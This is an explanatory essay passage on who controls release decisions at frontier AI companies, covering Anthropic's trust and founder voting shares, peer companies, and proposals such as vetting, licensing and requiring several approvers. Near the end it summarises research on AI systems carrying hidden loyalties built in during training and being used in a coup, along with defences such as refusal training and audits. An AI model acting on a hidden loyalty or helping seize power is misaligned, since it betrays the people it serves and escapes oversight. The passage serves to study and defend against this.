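The trust has also been slow to use its main power. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. In May one of those appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty five months later.

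That left three directors chosen by the trust: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei's side would have won a split between the two groups. Kingston, a business ethicist, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority of the board.

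The conflict-of-interest exception would presumably have stopped Amodei from voting on his own dismissal. It might not have covered a dispute over releasing a model, in which case the trust's appointees could have lost on a casting vote. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

### The founders' 50.1%

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, before the share sale, that the founders had never had extra votes. They now have a single share, held through a jointly owned company called the Founder LLC, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The public's shares together carry the other 49.9%, however many the public buys. The general vote also fills the three board seats that the trust does not, so the founders can now choose all three of those directors. Outside investors used to elect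 one of them.

The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. His figures imply that the seven together held about a tenth of the company before the sale. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still a majority of the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charities that own shares have irrevocably given Amodei, the chief executive, the right to vote them, so some gifts need not reduce his influence.

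In a draft of the prospectus, the company justified this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026)). Anthropic was judging its own leaders, and nobody outside the company had to agree. Like other founders, the seven never had to compete for their posts.

A better argument for the founders' votes is that they protect directors who allow a dangerous model to be delayed. Delay costs money, and ordinary shareholders might try to replace those directors, but they cannot do so without the founders' consent. The votes would also protect founders who released a model too early, and then only the trust's appointees on the board could act against them.

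Lichtenberg also cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, American technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures only weakly support founder control, because founders whose companies already look promising can more easily demand extra votes. Share prices also don't reflect most harm to outsiders.

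Of the seven founders, a majority of those still in the Founder LLC decides how to use the 50.1%. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so ordinary shareholders decide. As founders leave, the bloc keeps its full weight but fewer people direct it.

| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct the 50.1% |
|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | 4 |
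| 4 or 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | None: the share lapses |

Two people could therefore end up controlling a company that raised well over $100 billion from investors. If one of the last three then left and nobody took their place, ordinary shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four, because its right to do so doesn't expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust's choice of trustees may matter most in a decade or two, when today's founders have gone and the trustees are people nobody at the company's founding had met.

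### Who can override the trust

The trust's designers allowed for the possibility that it would work badly. Morley and colleagues described three ways to change it. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change, and so could the trustees and directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe" and designed the required majority to grow with the trust's powers.

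Critics focused on the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that the company had not said how large the majority had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could abolish the trust. A follow-up, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, found thresholds in the charter the company had filed in Delaware. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), from late 2025 a change to the trust's rights needed approval from holders of either 85% of the voting power or 75% of the founders' voting stock.

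Three-quarters of the directors also had to approve any such change to the charter. Anthropic then planned a board of five, with three members chosen by the trust, so a change would need four votes, including at least two from the trust's appointees. This was strong protection, but it covered only the charter. The trust agreement, a separate contract, remained secret and might have contained an easier route.

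Anthropic rewrote the charter in September 2026. loops read the new version, found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must lie in the trust agreement. Anthropic published that agreement in October as an exhibit to the prospectus, answering a long-standing complaint about secrecy.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The new share classes fit this reading. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that carry no claim on profits and a vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote also fits, since it falls far short of any supermajority like the old 85% and they would need someone else's support to reach one.

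The founders' share has also changed investors' position. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper by legal scholars who considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors held a "kill switch" over the trust. Under the new structure, the holders of all the ordinary shares together cannot win a simple majority of the general vote if the founders oppose them. The two largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in shares that normally carry no vote.

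The danger to the trust now comes mainly from inside the company. The employees' votes check the founders only if employees are willing to oppose them, and at OpenAI nearly all the staff backed the chief executive against the board within days. Anthropic's staff may know more about its safety work than OpenAI's staff knew about Altman's dealings with his directors. But they also own shares whose value could fall in a public fight, and they work for the people they would have to vote against. Rijo reports that employees lose their voting shares if they join a competitor. This keeps rivals' staff out of the vote but would do little to discourage a mass departure, since the voting shares are worth nothing.

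### Who decides on a release

The trustees do not normally approve new models. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and the trust to focus on long-range issues. The trust could, for example, make sure leaders had reasons to test models carefully instead of racing to be first.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is more specific. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and shared it with the board and the trust. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, another founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Both people who had to agree therefore belonged to the group of seven that now holds the 50.1%. This resembles a two-person rule, but the two had worked together for years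 and had similar fortunes at stake, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

The trustees have no vote on a release, except in the special cases where version 3.0 of the policy, from 2026, requires their consent. The charter that loops described entitles them to advance notice of some other steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. They could then ask their directors to intervene, which those directors could do only if they had the votes.

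The prospectus adds little on this point. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the company defer to its board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. A safety policy is also easier to change than a charter. If the founders and the trust's directors disagreed about a release, they might first have to settle who had the authority to decide.

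Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It could do both. The first trustees owed their seats to the company, and existing trustees choose each new one, somewhat as cardinals appointed by one pope elect the next. Consultation also gives executives a chance to object to a candidate before the trustees vote, and outsiders have no comparable opportunity.

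Anthropic (2026) replies that the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", and that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. The company has always called the trust an experiment, and when it announced the trust in 2023, it said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. The trustees have real legal power and have used it to appoint experienced directors. But no public record shows them removing a director or opposing the company's leaders. Like the absence of refusals by British bank regulators, this is hard to interpret, especially as any disagreements may have stayed private.

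### Google, Meta and SpaceX

At Google, Meta and SpaceX, no outside trust elects directors, so the founders' votes face less opposition. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet, that carry ten votes each. In 2025 these shares gave them slightly more than half of all votes, although they had handed the chief executive's job to Sundar Pichai in 2019. Voting together, they can replace the board, and through it the chief executive, but if they disagree, neither has a majority and other shareholders decide.

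Under the February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted the case that it was safe. The framework named several internal councils that might review the company's plans. A council can draw on more expertise than one executive has, but its members are employees, and outsiders cannot see who they are or how they vote.

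Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is its chairman and chief executive and controls about 60% of the votes. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him, but he could then vote them out. The company's 2025 Frontier AI Framework let an unnamed "leadership team" approve a model or ask for more tests or safeguards. That year Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer, as part of a deal in which Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research laboratory, left within months. The appointment put Wang in charge of Meta's most advanced models, and Zuckerberg's voting control meant that no one else could have blocked it for long.

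SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Elon Musk had founded both companies and held a majority of SpaceX's votes. By then about half of xAI's twelve founders had left, so fewer people could speak to him as a partner instead of an employee. xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework made designated staff responsible for particular risks, but they worked for Musk. His co-founders at OpenAI had been able to refuse him total control because he did not yet have the votes.

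## Proposals for choosing and checking those who release AI models

No outside body is required to judge whether the heads of the leading AI companies are fit to decide on releases. Some reformers want to screen these people, some want to choose better people, and some want releases to depend less on any one person's character.

### What the rules require now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they make sure their staff follow the framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. None of these requirements restricts who can be chief executive.

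In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access to new models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

Companies then made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include rules on who may approve a release and what that person must know. So far, neither SB 53 nor the announced commitments set any standard of character or competence for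 that person.

### Tests for dark traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, proposed screening for dark personality traits in candidates for posts such as head of government or chief executive. They expect a leader with strong dark traits to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions in an advanced AI project. They concede that the evidence linking such leaders to many of the broader dangers they list is fairly weak.

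They also concede that no existing test is good enough. Most are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever candidate can lie. Former colleagues are harder to manipulate, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but researchers would have to develop them using people diagnosed as psychopaths. Many of those people were identified because they committed crimes, whereas the most dangerous candidates control their impulses and have no such record.

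The management professor Michael Watkins made a similar case in the week OpenAI reinstated Altman. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), he compared AI companies' leaders with people who control weapons of mass destruction and offered an illustrative fitness test. It asks whether people take risks, lack empathy or worry a lot about making mistakes, though someone about to release a dangerous model ought to worry about mistakes. Watkins also wrote that trained psychologists assess the people who control such weapons, but in the US nuclear programme the unit's commander makes that judgement.

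Even in such a small group, a fairly accurate test could cause trouble. Suppose six companies each have one person who decides on releases, and all six are fit for the role. A test that wrongly flags 10% of fit people would have a 47% chance of flagging at least one of them. That person might have thousands of loyal employees and control a majority of shareholder votes.

Doing nothing has risks too. *What is malevolence*, a later article on dark traits, argues that there would be a real danger even if the six people controlling the most powerful AI were no worse than average. If 2% of people had dangerously strong dark traits, the chance that at least one of the six had them would be 11%. The article also argues that people in power are likely to be worse than average, partly because dark traits are linked to gaining and keeping power. If 4% of people in power had such traits, the chance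 would be 22%.

Althaus and Baumann answer the complaint that such screening is too intrusive by comparing it to vetting for a top-secret clearance. Investigators already interview former spouses and neighbours and read psychiatric records, which people accept because so much is at stake. But a test for cruelty or deceit would pass a kind, honest executive who was far too confident in the company's safeguards. A moderator of the forum LessWrong, who recommended *What is malevolence*, preferred to build organisations in which manipulation is impractical or not worthwhile for anyone.

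### Clearances for AI staff

AI companies already vet employees, largely to keep out spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to look for risks among its employees. In its filing for a share sale, Anthropic warns of applicants with false identities and of foreign states or competitors pressuring employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

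Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes matching the depth of vetting to the damage a person's access could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of official watch lists. Investigators would look at the foreign travel and contacts of people who use unreleased models or test them for biological and cyber dangers. The strictest vetting would apply to the few who could disable a model's safeguards or move its weights, the files that make up the trained model. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire and be continuously evaluated for foreign influence and financial trouble.

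California law requires an employer that commissions certain outside investigations of job candidates to tell them what the investigations cover, get their consent and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and lists vetting as one area where they could help.

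Strict vetting could also drive away researchers the companies need. In 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Just Security therefore proposes that investigators judge each person's conduct and contacts instead of nationality.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

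Vetting people according to their access is a sensible defence against theft, but it could miss the person who decides whether to release a model. A chief executive who never handles the weights might get a lighter check than an engineer who maintains the servers. The company could easily add the chief executive to the strictest tier, but a clearance investigation looks for things like foreign ties, debts and lies. It would reveal little about how an executive would act if a rival were about to launch and a safety test had given a doubtful result.

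### Licensing people or testing models

Much of the American debate in 2026 was about whether to copy FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar industry-funded body under federal supervision. Companies would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That month the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

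FINRA registers individual brokers and the FAA licenses pilots, but the AI proposals mainly concern models and companies. Under Hassabis's plan, the new body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The legal researcher Mark Thomas had proposed a version of this plan in April. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes penalties only for the company: fines, suspension of a model and, in extreme cases, a ban on operating.

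Thomas's fuller plan, set out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), does include a licence for individuals. Each company would designate safety officers, and the regulator could require those who sign off on the compulsory evaluations to hold one. The officers would be personally accountable, but they would also have a professional body outside the company and a credential that other employers recognise, so an officer who refused to sign could find another job more easily.

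The chief executive would not need a licence and could appoint a compliant officer, which is an obvious weakness. But Thomas would not let a company deploy a model until the model had passed the evaluations, so an officer's refusal could hold up a release. This would give the officer a role like the second person's under a two-person rule. The check would be weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer with another licence holder. Requiring the regulator to approve any dismissal would help, but Thomas does not propose this.

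Thomas has given more thought to choosing the regulator's own board, and proposes that independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Members would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Hassabis imagines winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, on the board, but Thomas would rather have people with good judgement and experience of challenging management the way activist investors do.

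The double majority should produce members whom both sides respect, but it also lets the companies reject anyone they expect to be strict. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a balanced board can guarantee independence. They compare industry funding to the way companies issuing debt paid the agencies that rated it before the 2008 crisis. They would use only money from outside the industry to develop safety standards, and have public-interest institutions carry out the tests.

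The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has the opposite worry, that the government will gradually take over. Congress expanded federal power over the securities industry's self-regulators in 1975, and officials used informal pressure to steer them. Thomas accepts that any regulator may fall under the influence of industry or politicians, but he argues that a private board would at least be safer from the president, who can now dismiss the leaders of independent federal agencies at will.

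### Choosing wiser people

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, likes the idea of governments picking five people for their wisdom and sanity to govern the most powerful AI. He would ask trusted acquaintances for names and look for people several of them recommended independently. He would favour older people who had come through intense pressure without changing deeply, who could be persuaded by a good argument, and who had little personal stake in the outcome.

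A critic replied that choosing wise people raises some of the same problems as making an AI system safe. Nobody has an exact definition of wisdom, people may behave differently once they have power, and candidates may try to deceive the selectors. Harms admits he could not reliably succeed against people trying to manipulate him, and he does not trust governments to choose well. He values the idea as a picture of what success might look like.

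His method has strengths, because independent recommendations are better evidence than a shared reputation, and an older person with no stake in the outcome has less reason to please anyone. But the method works best when nobody knows a search is under way. Once governments announced that five people would control the most powerful AI, ambitious candidates would cultivate a reputation for wisdom, and each government would want someone wise who would also serve its interests.

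Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think it is a mistake to rely on company heads at all. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise governments to give them no influence over plans to stop dangerous AI. They argue that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that another developer would carry on even if he succeeded. They also doubt that most of the leading executives are honest enough to make deals with.

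The claim that a reluctant chief executive would be replaced fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when staff and investors defeated the board. It fits Meta less well, since Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes. The point about rival developers is stronger, because even a founder with complete control cannot stop another company.

The best objection is that governments need the companies' knowledge, and that executives will keep making release decisions until someone takes that power away from them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a halt would require experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance, rather than on building more capable models. This is a good reason to deny executives a veto over public policy, but it does not help a board that has to decide next month who should approve a release.

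The public could also have a say in appointments. In June 2023, five months before his dismissal, Altman told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with control of OpenAI and that its board should eventually be democratised to include all of humanity, but he did not explain how. Nguyen and colleagues more modestly propose that the new regulator reserve places for allied governments and public-interest groups.

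Public appointment would give some influence to the people who bear the risk. But most voters would know little about the candidates beyond the same public image, and politicians could reward supporters with seats. If the public appointed only one or two members of a larger board, a bad choice would do less damage, and the public would still have someone who could see the evidence and object.

### Requiring several people to agree

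Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove an old protection against the abuse of power. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a head of state or a company's leader might need very few accomplices. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, they might have a hidden loyalty built in during training, or a small group might keep the most powerful ones to itself.

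The three researchers propose training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. Wider access creates more opportunities for theft and careless use, but a company could limit it to a few bodies that check one another, such as a legislature and independent auditors. The argument for sharing control also applies to safety checks within a company. If AI agents do most of the testing and deployment, an executive may no longer need the engineers who might have refused to release a model.

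*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards in case the US government takes over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject key steps, such as training a new model. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Staff could also object through a formal process that had to resolve their concerns, and a representative would speak for them so they could stay anonymous.

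Information would also have to reach the board quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US system set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings, which cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff reportedly linked suspicious activity to the company's own tests more than three weeks before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack.

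A government that believed it was in a race might ignore such a board or fill it with people who would agree with it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a single national project is a good idea, but she argues that its leaders must be willing to give up the race if they find they cannot build such AI safely. A board backed by an act of Congress would be harder to ignore than a company's committee, but a national project would have no domestic competitor whose staff could expose its mistakes.

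A private company could also have several people share the decision. Suppose that each approver has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one, and that their errors are independent.

| Approval needed | Dangerous model approved | Safe model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
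| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A unanimous vote is very safe but rejects many good models. This may be acceptable if a rejection means only a few more weeks of testing, but it would be harmful if the model could have found a cure or fixed a security flaw. A majority vote of five people makes both errors, approving an unsafe model and rejecting a good one, less than a tenth as often as one person deciding alone.

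These figures no longer hold if all the approvers rely on the same evidence. If there is a 5% chance that a flawed test report convinces all of them that a dangerous model is safe, they will approve at least 5% of dangerous models, no matter how many approvers must agree. A company would therefore gain more from giving one approver a separate team of testers than from adding two more approvers who read the same report. Different people should also appoint the approvers, since a chief executive who appoints all five may in effect control all five votes.

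### When vetting becomes a test of loyalty

Officials who can declare people unfit can use that power against opponents. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label critics as psychopaths. Security clearances carry a similar risk. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission stripped the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer of his clearance after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission cited his character and associations, but in 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process was flawed.

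In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected Trump's claims that the 2020 election was rigged. In a memorandum, Trump accused Krebs of using his office to suppress conservative views, and suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An AI company that needed cleared staff would have a strong reason not to employ the president's critics.

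The government has already used a security power against an AI company during a policy dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a company's products out of military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

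The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the majority agreed. This is a serious concern, because a commander cannot safely depend on a system whose behaviour the supplier might change. And elected leaders, not a company, should decide what weapons the country uses. But the Pentagon could have met both concerns by buying from another supplier, without declaring Anthropic a risk.

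In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer covers both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

Both designations concerned a company, not the fitness of its leaders. Still, the case shows how hard it can be to tell a security judgement from punishment for disagreeing, even when judges can examine the government's reasons. An individual without Anthropic's money and lawyers would find such a judgement harder to challenge. Just Security's plan to send employers only a recommendation would make this worse, because neither the employer nor the candidate could check the evidence behind it.

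A law that fixed the grounds for disqualifying someone from approving releases would make it harder for a president to choose who runs an AI company by declaring everyone else a risk. The grounds could include a conviction for fraud or a proven lie to a regulator, and exclude political opinions and criticism of the government. Officials would have to give the candidate written reasons for a rejection, and a judge with access to the secret evidence could hear appeals. Like FINRA's rules, the law would miss unfit people whom nobody had yet caught.
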